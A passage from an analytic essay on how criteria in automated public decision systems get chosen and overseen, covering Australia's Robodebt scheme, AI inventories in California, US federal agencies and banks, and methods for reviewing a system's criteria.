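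If many people really produced the points for renting together, the city's files should contain a test report and a launch approval but nothing about renters, because nobody discussed them. The programmer who knew about the placeholder will probably have left. Clerks at the counter will have heard renters complain but can't change a score, and the head of parking sees only monthly totals.

Such mistakes can last because automation leaves front-line staff without the discretion to correct a bad rule, as Caetano, Davis and colleagues explain in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (2022). They think many of the resulting risks are unintended and come from weak governance, not from anyone deliberately taking a risk for a reward.

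A hidden choice leaves different evidence, such as a written criterion that someone later deleted, legal advice that stayed in draft, or warnings that reached people who could have acted on them.

### A casual worker's fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the two explanations because investigators have read its files and questioned its officials under oath. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019, sending people demands to repay welfare benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law.

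A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took the year's total from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided that total equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the department demanded money back.

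Suppose a woman packs fruit during the harvest and has little work for the rest of the year. The benefit is $600 a fortnight. She can earn $150 a fortnight before it falls, and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. She reports everything correctly and earns $18,200 in the year, which averages $700 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 8 harvest fortnights | 4 fortnights with one shift | 14 fortnights without work |
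|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,200 | $150 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 | $600 |
| Averaged pay | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | Not relevant | $325 | $325 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $275 | $275 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $275 in each of 18 fortnights, for a total debt of $4,950, although she owes nothing. To prove that, she needs payslips, possibly from years ago, since the scheme went back to 2010-11.

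Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

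### What the officials knew

The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. Its findings on the scheme's origins give the many-hands explanation some support (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services who were under pressure to do more checks. In June 2014 they wrote that the law already let them average income, but the section they cited allowed it only in specific circumstances. Two of the officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time the plan was unlawful. A director, Tenille Collins, told the inquiry that her team was still working out what to test on 8 December 2014, and that a draft policy proposal existed two days later. The New Daily (2023) reported that she worried about the rush but didn't consider whether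 the scheme was legal.

Other evidence suggests the choice was deliberate. That same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent differed. Social Services obtained internal legal advice that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015, Social Services official Andrew Whitecross advised strongly against the plan.

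Human Services responded by changing how it described the proposal. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for it, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief, along with any mention of the need for new legislation. The version that the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February 2015 did mention that need. But the final proposal, which went to a Cabinet committee in March, didn't mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it. By then Whitecross had returned to his usual post and no longer had a say.

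The number of people affected does seem to have been partly unplanned. In a mid-2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people didn't respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed, and the scheme used averaging when people didn't respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's head, but Withnell said it wouldn't go to her. Karen Harfield, who later managed compliance, said she learned by about September 2016 that averaging was reaching more people than intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022).

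After the scheme started, warnings reached increasingly senior people.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised problems with her managers and then with the department's head, Kathryn Campbell | The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was insufficient evidence for a debt | Human Services didn't appeal, and kept averaging |
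| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a damaging draft advice | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers thought a woman challenging her debt had good prospects | Human Services took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful | The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November |

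The Commonwealth Ombudsman could have ended the scheme much earlier. When his office investigated in January 2017, Social Services officials met his staff without mentioning the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained new advice that averaging was acceptable as "a last resort". In March they sent him both pieces of advice and said Human Services had adjusted the plan since 2014. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false and meant to mislead. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services and concluded that the scheme was lawful, and officials cited the report for years.

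### A chosen criterion

In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, leaned towards the innocent explanation in a class action by people the scheme had pursued. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. Given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, he wrote, one should usually choose the stuff-up. That was reasonable on the material he had, but the Royal Commission later obtained many thousands of documents, some of which showed that officials had received legal advice against averaging and had removed the word "averaging" from proposals.

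The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officials that the revised plan wouldn't use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

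The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why a proposal that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his departments' assurances, as ministers normally did. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The anti-corruption commission also thought officials would probably have told him they now understood the law better if he had asked. But it was deciding whether he had been dishonest, a narrower question than whether he should have asked.

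They also differ on whether averaging was new. Morrison told the Royal Commission he had heard it was an established practice, and the Royal Commission rejected this as untrue. The anti-corruption investigation found that staff had long used averaging as a last resort, after a compliance officer had looked for better evidence. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) takes this finding to show that his evidence was not untrue. The finding does support his claim that the practice existed, but the investigation left open whether anyone had told him about it before the Cabinet committee met.

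On either account, officials chose averaging as a criterion. They proposed it in writing, defended it and counted on it for the savings. Even two of the officials whom Withnell had misled realised before the Cabinet committee met that the plan still used averaging, and came to accept it. The choice was never formal, because the committee approved a document that left averaging out, and in any case only Parliament could have changed the law. Nobody seems to have chosen how many people averaging would affect, and some staff sincerely thought they were automating something the department had always done. From early 2017, though, the people running the scheme had enough warnings that keeping it going was also a choice.

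So a person can cause the pattern that Thompson described. Cabinet members who hadn't followed the proposal's development could have refused to approve it. But the final document was likely to mislead them, because an official who knew about the averaging had deleted the reference to it.

In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times (The New Daily, 2024). It named only two of them, former department heads Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon (SBS News). The 2021 class action settlement had paid out about A$112 million on top of refunds. The claimants' lawyers appealed against it after the Royal Commission, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), about A$3,800 for each of roughly 125,000 registered claimants.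 The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026).

### Blaming the nearest person

Looking for someone who chose a criterion can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In the parking city, the operator could be the inspector who turns up at the nurse's flat.

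Robodebt had people in that position. In early 2017 the government added a manual step before the software could calculate a debt from averages, but the staff involved had no power to drop averaging. According to the journalist Chris Johnson (2023), anonymous front-line staff told the Royal Commission that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. If that is true, their knowledge matters morally, but it doesn't mean they chose the criterion. Taylor's experience also suggests that a complaint from the front line could achieve little.

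Senior people can end up as crumple zones too. Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of Human Services, had primary charge of the scheme. She died in 2021, and The Mandarin's *Robodebt’s reckoning shows a system capable of countering itself* regrets that her side of the story will never come out. The anti-corruption investigation found that she had put unreasonable pressure on staff and had probably told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver a critical report, a decision that the Royal Commission had attributed to Campbell. The finding about the report had some support, since Golightly managed the contract and Campbell denied on oath giving the instruction. But none of the documents that PwC produced recorded the instruction, and Golightly couldn't answer, so the finding is less secure than the ones about Withnell and Wilson, whom the investigators could question.

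Elish's point is a good reason to be careful about whom to blame, but it doesn't support an organisation's claim that nobody chose the criterion, because if the operator had no control over it, someone else probably did.

### When staff experience is a good reason

An organisation may also reply that its criterion came from experience, and that this is a respectable origin. DUO, the Dutch student grants office, paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and it based its risk profile for catching false claims on its staff's experience. People who do a job for years learn things that no database records. An inspector in the parking city may know that one block of flats has entrances on two streets, so residents' cars are often registered at what looks like a different address. A rule that ignores the mismatch for this block would spare honest people a visit, and a statistician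 without the inspector's knowledge would not have thought of it.

Experience is less reliable when staff see only the cases they chose to check. Suppose another inspector has visited 300 renters and 50 homeowners and found cheating in 20 percent of each group. He accurately remembers catching 60 renters and 10 owners, and sincerely but wrongly concludes that renters are the problem. Visits to randomly chosen addresses would correct him, provided someone writes down his rule, compares the results with it and is allowed to drop it.

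A rule can also be sound when staff apply it but fail when software does. The Royal Commission found that before Robodebt, staff averaged income fairly seldom, usually with the person's agreement and with other information suggesting that the result was right. The software kept the arithmetic but dropped these conditions, which had made the practice defensible, so the claim "We have always done this" was only half true.

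The department was also selective about whose experience counted. In early 2017 Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department kept saying publicly that nothing had changed. An organisation can't credibly defend a rule as based on its staff's experience while ignoring staff who report that the rule is wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with front-line staff during the design of new programmes, and better ways for them to report problems afterwards.

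The defence works if the organisation has tested the rule on cases the rule didn't select, and if staff and the people affected can challenge the rule. Long use alone doesn't count for much, since an untested rule can survive for years because nobody looks at the people it misses.

### Who could act, who knew and who gained

Whether "nobody chose it" is true in a particular case depends largely on facts someone can look up. It helps to start with who could have changed the criterion, which in the parking city means anyone who can edit the points table or order an edit. A clerk who can do neither may know all about the renters and still not be responsible for the points.

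Whether "nobody chose it" is an excuse also depends on who was told about the criterion's effects, and when, so the answer can change during the life of a system. Australia's compliance software went on cancelling payments after the law changed from "must" to "may". The division of work among many people can explain why this happened at first, since neither the policy team nor the lawyers saw the problem, but not why it continued in the last few months, when the department already had draft legal advice.

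People can avoid being told something, or at least avoid a record of being told. Draft legal advice makes this easier because officials can treat it as unfinished. The Royal Commission recommended that the departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they decided not to. By February 2026 the government had implemented most of the inquiry's 13 recommendations on government lawyers, and a few were still in progress.

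Leaving the criterion alone also benefited Human Services and some officials. The brief that Morrison signed linked averaging to 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. Human Services couldn't have delivered those savings without averaging. Later, officials who had vouched for the scheme had a more personal reason to leave it alone, because stopping it would have raised questions about their earlier assurances.

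Benefiting from a criterion doesn't prove that someone knew about it. The points for renting help keep the inspectors busy, which benefits the head of parking whether or not she has ever seen the points table. Her position is different if she has a folder of renters' complaints, could delete the points immediately, and has promised the council more fraud cases by the end of the year.

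## Do inventories find these systems?

Renters can't ask the head of parking to justify their 10 points unless someone knows that the points table exists. An inventory is supposed to make sure that someone does, so that managers and auditors know what there is to check and can start with the systems that affect people most. But most inventories miss many systems and record little about the criteria used by those they include.

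### What an entry should cover

An organisation first has to decide what counts as one entry in its inventory. In the parking city, the inspectors use the model's scores to choose homes to visit, and the housing office uses the same scores to choose tenants to investigate. An inventory of models would have one entry for both uses. If the city listed decisions instead, the housing office's use would have its own entry, which would show that the office treats a score for permit fraud as a sign that a tenant has moved out.

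The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, lists three uses of one tool under a single entry in its AI inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the IRS developed the tool to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to select returns that look risky. IRS officials defended the single entry by saying that the uses have a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could weigh the risks for each group of taxpayers. GAO has the better argument, since a criterion that is fine for research may need a stronger justification when it is used to single people out as likely underpayers.

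The city still needs a record of the model itself, because someone has to know that two decisions will change when the parking team retrains it. The simplest arrangement is one entry per decision, with a link to every model, rule set or prompt that affects it.

An inventory that lists only product names doesn't show what criteria the systems use. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has an entry for "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails using AI." The entry gives the product, M365 Copilot, and an estimate of 1 to 100 users, but not how emails are ranked. The rules let agencies report 20 common uses of AI in this brief form, which is probably enough for meeting notes. But if an agency uses AI to sort complaints from the public, the sorting affects who has to wait.

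For the parking city's old points table, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether a permit waits up to six weeks for an inspector's visit |
| Inputs | Car registration, time at the address, renting, permits per address |
| Cut-off | 60 points, which gives two inspectors a full week |
| Source of authority | By-law on checking addresses; no approval found for the points for renting |
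| Owner | Head of parking |
| Last change | Exemption for northern postcodes, added during the postal strike |

The words "no approval found" are the most valuable part of the form, because whoever fills it in has to look for an approval and then either name it or state that they found none.

Official inventory forms have no field for criteria that nobody formally chose. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's inventory. Federal agencies follow *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. For banks, the fullest list of fields is in old guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2011).

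| Field | California Legislature | OMB | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Yes | The problem the AI should solve, and its outputs | Purpose and intended use |
| Inputs | Categories of data | Data for training and testing; demographic variables | Type and source |
| Cut-offs | No | No | No |
| Source of authority | No | No | No |
| Owner | No | A contact email | Names of people responsible for development and validation |
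| Last change | No | Start date only | Yes |

OMB's form asks whether a system has an "Authorization to Operate", but that is a security approval and doesn't cover the system's criteria. The question about demographic variables comes closest to exposing a criterion. It would have revealed the use of age and gender in Rotterdam's welfare model, but it covers only variables that a model uses explicitly, so a postcode that stands in for ethnicity could go unreported.

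Busy staff may leave a longer form half empty or not report the system at all. IRS officials told GAO that they would rather have an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than no entry. This is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings. An organisation could accept those three fields for such tools and require all six for any system that changes what happens to a person.

### Finding what nobody reported

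Most inventories start with a survey in which each department lists its own systems, so they can miss systems that a department doesn't realise it should list. The IRS uses a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible didn't know that the service used AI. The agency's criminal investigators also had several contracted AI tools that gather online information to build cases, none of which were in the inventory. Some staff knew about the rules for AI but didn't know that they applied to contracted tools.

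Agencies can look for such tools in their purchasing records. In May 2025, IRS procurement officials said they had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. They warned that a keyword search would miss some tools because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants, not the technology. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought they were feasible. GAO noted that the AI governance team could suggest better search terms and that the IRS had already bought software that could search the full text of its contracts.

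A study commissioned by the New South Wales Ombudsman in Australia shows how much a survey can miss. For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) mapped automated decision-making in state agencies and local councils. They surveyed officials, searched websites, annual reports and procurement data, and interviewed public servants about a few systems. According to the news site Cyber Security Connect, the survey uncovered 275 tools, though only about a quarter of the 439 public bodies took part. The search of public sources found another 702 potential tools. The researchers, who call their work "a mapping, not a counting", had only public descriptions of these tools, so some may not be decision systems.

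The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) explains some of the difficulty. Few departments seemed to have a single unit that could see all their systems. Agencies sometimes assumed, wrongly, that a system didn't count if a person was involved at some point. Some officials worried that publishing a system's name would create a security risk. Participation was voluntary, and the researchers had few ways to check what agencies told them.

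Purchasing records don't list systems that staff build themselves, like the parking city's spreadsheet. To find those, a database administrator could list everyone who reads the permit scores, which would turn up the housing office. A programmer could search the code for lists of postcodes and would find the exemption left over from the postal strike. Complaints can also help, since a system is probably sorting applications if renters keep asking why their permits take six weeks.

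Interviews may be the only way to find a prompt on someone's laptop, and the wording of the question matters. A clerk who is asked "Do you use an automated decision system?" will probably say no. If the interviewer asks how she knows which case to open next, she may describe a sorted list that arrives every morning from a file a former colleague set up. It also helps to begin by listing every way the city can refuse, delay, charge or inspect a resident, and then ask staff how they make each of those decisions.

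Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many systems both missed. Suppose a survey of the city finds 30 systems, a search of contracts finds 20, and 10 systems are on both lists. The contract search found a third of the systems in the survey. If it also found about a third of all systems, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 40, so about 20 are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true number of systems is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss homemade spreadsheets.

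### California's two reports

In 2024 the California Department of Technology sent 204 state agencies the legal definition of a high-risk automated decision system and asked them to report any they had. It received 198 replies, and no agency reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

The state's prisons had been using the commercial tool COMPAS for at least a decade, and its unemployment agency's fraud tool had already stopped payments on 1.1 million claims. CalMatters reported that legislative staff had also estimated that a bill requiring risk assessments of similar algorithms would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, couldn't fully explain the discrepancy. He said agencies were responsible for interpreting the law, and that his department didn't know whether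 or how an agency was using a tool, even when the agency had a contract for it. The 97 percent response rate therefore measured only how many agencies had answered the email.

The next report, published in June 2026, is much better. The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies; 175 replied and the other seven were exempt. The report lists six high-risk systems in use.

| System | What it affects | Criteria in the entry |
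|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Which rehabilitation programmes prisoners are referred to | Six categories, such as substance abuse; no cut-off for a "high" score |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prisoners' access to programmes and their supervision on parole | Age, gender, criminal record; a score of 5 excludes people from two programmes |
| Parole violation system | Penalties for violations, and advice on ending parole | Risk score, severity of the violation, housing, work and others; no weights |
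| Proctorio | Which students an exam monitor flags for possible cheating | Data such as gaze and mouse position; no definition of suspicious behaviour |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Which essays it flags as AI-written | The text of the assignment; no cut-off |
| Thomson Reuters fraud tool | Which benefit claimants have to send more information | Data including criminal records and phone location; no cut-off |

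The Static Risk Assessment scores prisoners from 1 to 5 for their risk of being arrested for a felony within three years of release. Anyone who scores 5 is ineligible for the state's two community reentry programmes and gets the strictest kind of parole supervision. Because the inventory entry discloses this cut-off and the use of gender in scoring, a prisoner's lawyer can now ask the reasons for both. The entry cites the regulation that requires the tool but gives no reason for the cut-off.

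The same entry describes a limited right of appeal. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The county can correct a wrong conviction in the record, but presumably can't change the criteria. The inventory also lists the score as an input to the parole violation system, so a mistake in the score could affect that system too.

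KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* says the technology department's report attributes the longer list to examining the replies more thoroughly, including through meetings with agencies. But the report describes questioning agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those meetings help remove systems that don't belong on the list, but are much less likely to uncover a system at an agency that reported nothing. Agencies could also add systems after the deadline, however.

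Six agencies withdrew seven systems. Most of these decisions look sensible, such as those on traffic research, cybersecurity software and cameras whose automated features were switched off. One of the seven was a funding portal at the state's health care access department. The agency stated that the portal didn't materially affect any person, which may be right. It also argued that the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If the portal applies fixed rules to decide who is eligible for money, those rules are criteria, but California's definition doesn't cover them.

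The law's wording also causes difficulties. It covers any system that serves "to assist or replace human discretionary decisions", and "assist" is broad enough to include a score that staff merely look at. But when the transport department withdrew one of its systems, it wrote that the system didn't "substantially assist" anyone's decisions, a stricter test than the law's. The stricter test made no difference in that case, because the system only informed general research, but it could matter a great deal for a risk score that staff describe as one factor among many.

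"Discretionary" narrows the definition again, since software that applies a mandatory rule arguably replaces no discretion. Australia's compliance software shows why this is awkward. Its automatic cancellations replaced no discretion until Parliament changed "must" to "may", and then they did, although the code was the same. Under a test like California's, someone would have had to notice the new wording and update the inventory. (As ordinary rule-based software, the system would probably fall outside California's definition anyway.)

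The law is also unclear about which areas it covers. It lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice, and the technology department points out that tax is not among them. But the law introduces the list with "including", so other decisions with legal effects can qualify, and the unemployment agency and the cannabis regulator both added their own categories. The Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income tax, was surveyed but doesn't appear in the results. It may have no such systems, or it may have read the list as complete. The law doesn't cover the courts, the legislature, the University of California or local governments.

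### Banks and their models

American bank regulators asked for inventories long before California did. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The definition covered methods based on expert judgment, as long as the result was a number. Banks were to list every model they were using or developing, or had recently retired. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which issued the guidance together, expected one party in each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory and internal auditors to check that it was accurate and complete. None of the public inventories described above has such a routine check.

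In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2, titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The guidance defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software not based on such theories. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

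Suppose a small-loans team adds up points for an applicant's job, rent and savings, and refuses anyone with fewer than 50. If a statistician worked out the points from thousands of past loans, the bank might well list the method as a model under either the 2011 or the 2026 definition. If a branch manager made the points up, the 2011 definition could arguably still cover the method as expert judgment, but the 2026 definition doesn't, because the method is simple arithmetic with no theory behind it. The applicant is refused in both cases, but the bank is less likely to list the made-up points, which have less evidence behind them.

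The regulators had reasons to narrow the definition. A large bank has a huge number of spreadsheets, and testing each one like a credit model would waste a lot of effort. The inventory also exists mainly to protect the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank that wrongly refuses a few hundred good applicants may barely notice the loss.

In a footnote to the new guidance, the Federal Reserve writes that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the choice of controls for "any tools, processes, or systems not covered". A bank that takes this seriously would keep a second list that includes its rule-based software, important spreadsheets and prompts. But the footnote lets the bank decide which controls are appropriate. The corresponding footnote in the 2011 guidance was firmer, and called for a "rigorous control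 process" for qualitative approaches that fell outside the definition of a model.

SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and it states that supervisors won't criticize banks for not complying with it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice", whereas the old version said that banks should keep one. Most large banks will presumably keep their inventories, because they need them to run their models. It is harder to predict whether they will keep listing the simple tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also says that the regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

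### The US federal inventory

The federal government's list is far longer than California's. It included 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't take part.

Even the growth of the list is hard to measure. Global Government Forum calculates a rise of 105 percent over 2024, while the research institute Brookings calculates 69 percent, apparently because they use different totals for 2024. Part of the rise isn't new AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, mainly of research projects, and not to any major change in what the agency does (from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Rule changes can also remove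 systems from the list. Agencies had to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024.

Agencies have to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for systems that they consider "high-impact". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of these, and finds that more than 85 percent of the deployed ones lack some of the required information. As in California, the agencies classify their own systems. Under President Biden, the stricter rules applied if a system controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, but now they apply only if a system is the "principal basis" for a decision.

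This resembles the Home Office's argument that its visa tool only allocated applications to staff. A score that determines how closely an officer looks at someone is rarely the principal basis for the refusal, at least on paper. Brookings found 32 systems that lost their higher-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the agency said the system wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also decided that 110 other systems weren't high-impact, although the government's own rules presume that they are. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision-making process.

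Audits of agencies' inventories have found missing information and late entries. When GAO first checked them, for the 2022 fiscal year, only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. Its more recent audit of the IRS found at least one problem in 62 entries. The agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and over a quarter of the entries didn't state what benefit it expected. The IRS had begun work on a tool to identify possible insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025. It had also suspended its quality checks in early 2025, after staff cuts.

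In late 2024 the IRS had 107 entries in its internal inventory but published only 49 of them, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. Withholding can be justified for a tool used to catch criminals, but then an internal reviewer has to do the checking that journalists and lawyers do for disclosed tools.

A separate GAO audit published in May, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Small Business Administration had released its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements go back to 2020. Officials said they couldn't find out why there had been no earlier inventory because of missing records and staff turnover.

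The federal inventory also doesn't cover AI that agencies used through DOGE, according to Brookings. That would leave out the prompts behind the humanities grants and the Veterans Affairs contracts. However, the inventory does include two similar tools, reported by the Administration for Children and Families, that look for grants and job descriptions in conflict with the President's orders on diversity, equity and inclusion. Readers can learn that these tools exist, but they may not learn how the tools define a conflict, because OMB's form has no field for a prompt.

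### Registers that ask for more

Some European registers collect more useful information. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing public-sector tools, has fields for a senior responsible owner, the alternatives the organisation considered and how people review the tool's output. The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, has a field for a system's legal basis, so it comes closer than the American forms to recording the source of authority.

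But listing one legal basis for a whole system can hide criteria that nobody approved. The parking city could truthfully enter its by-law on checking addresses, which authorises the inspections but doesn't mention renters. To find out that nobody approved the 10 points given to renters, someone would have to check the authority for each line of the points table.

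## How are the criteria in a running system reviewed?

In a criteria review, reviewers list all the criteria in a running system and look for the authority behind each one. They then test whether each criterion predicts what it should, measure how it affects different groups, and look for a less harmful alternative. Someone with authority then keeps, changes or removes the criterion and records why. Checking for authority before testing prediction can save a lot of work, since a criterion that the law forbids must be removed however well it predicts.

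### Listing the criteria and finding their authority

The parking city's points are in the program's code, but the 60-point cut-off is in a settings file that a team leader can edit. Some criteria aren't in the software at all. For example, if inspectors follow a manual that puts the city centre first, people in the suburbs wait longer. DUO, the Dutch student grants office, also had criteria both inside and outside its software. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software sorted students into risk categories and staff then followed operational instructions on whom to investigate.

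Reviewers can easily miss criteria if they read the documentation instead of the code. The city's exemption for northern postcodes, left over from the postal strike, appears in no document. Reviewers can test their list of criteria by taking some old claims, changing one detail at a time and running them again. If a new postcode changes the result and postcodes aren't on the list, the list is incomplete. For a learned model, the list gives the target, the inputs and the cut-off instead of the weights.

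For each item, reviewers then look for a law, policy or signed approval that authorizes it. The most common mistake is to accept a general by-law. Authority can also lapse, as it did when Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may". If reviewers find no approval, the city can either switch the criterion off immediately or test it and ask the head of parking to decide.

Sometimes an organisation doesn't control its system well enough for a list of its criteria to stay accurate. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the government, developed a framework for checking them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone in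 such an organisation could change a cut-off soon after reviewers recorded it.

Only three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements, according to the Court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. The police didn't check their crime forecasting system for bias. Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and one of them couldn't verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

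The Court chose the nine algorithms partly because they were risky, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms. The published findings are mostly about how the systems are managed. An algorithm could probably pass the checks on access, contracts and bias and still contain a criterion that nobody approved.

### Does renting predict false claims?

Under the city's points table, a claim reaches the 60 points needed for a visit only if the car is registered at a different address, the claimant moved in recently, and the claimant rents, lives at an address that already has two permits, or both. The last two criteria are worth 10 points each. Among claimants who meet the first two conditions and whose address doesn't already have two permits, renters score 65 and get a visit, while homeowners score 55 and don't. Comparing these two groups shows what the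 points for renting add.

Last year the inspectors visited all 400 renters in this position. For the review, they also visit two randomly chosen groups: 400 of the 800 homeowners in the same position, and 400 claimants from everyone else whom the software didn't flag.

| Claims | Visits | False claims | Share false | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters with 65 points, flagged | 400 | 72 | 18% | 14–22% |
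| Homeowners with 55 points, not flagged | 400 | 68 | 17% | 13–21% |
| All other unflagged claims | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1–5% |

The likely range allows for luck in which claims the inspectors happened to visit. To calculate it for the renters, multiply the share of false claims by the share of honest ones (0.18 × 0.82), divide by the 400 visits, and take the square root. The result is about 0.019. Doubling it gives a margin of roughly 4 percentage points on either side of 18. About 95 in every 100 ranges calculated this way contain the true share. (The city visited every renter in this group, so for them the range describes what to expect from similar renters in other years.)

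A car registered at a different address, combined with a recent move, is a good sign of a false claim, whether the person rents or owns the home. Renting adds almost nothing, though the city can't rule out a small effect, because the same kind of calculation puts renters between about 4 points lower and 6 points higher than homeowners. The city would need four times as many visits to halve that range.

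The test can go wrong if inspectors know whom the software flagged, because they may search those homes harder. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) guards against this when it checks requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff see a mixture of requests that its model rated high and low risk, but they don't see the ratings or know that the model sent the requests.

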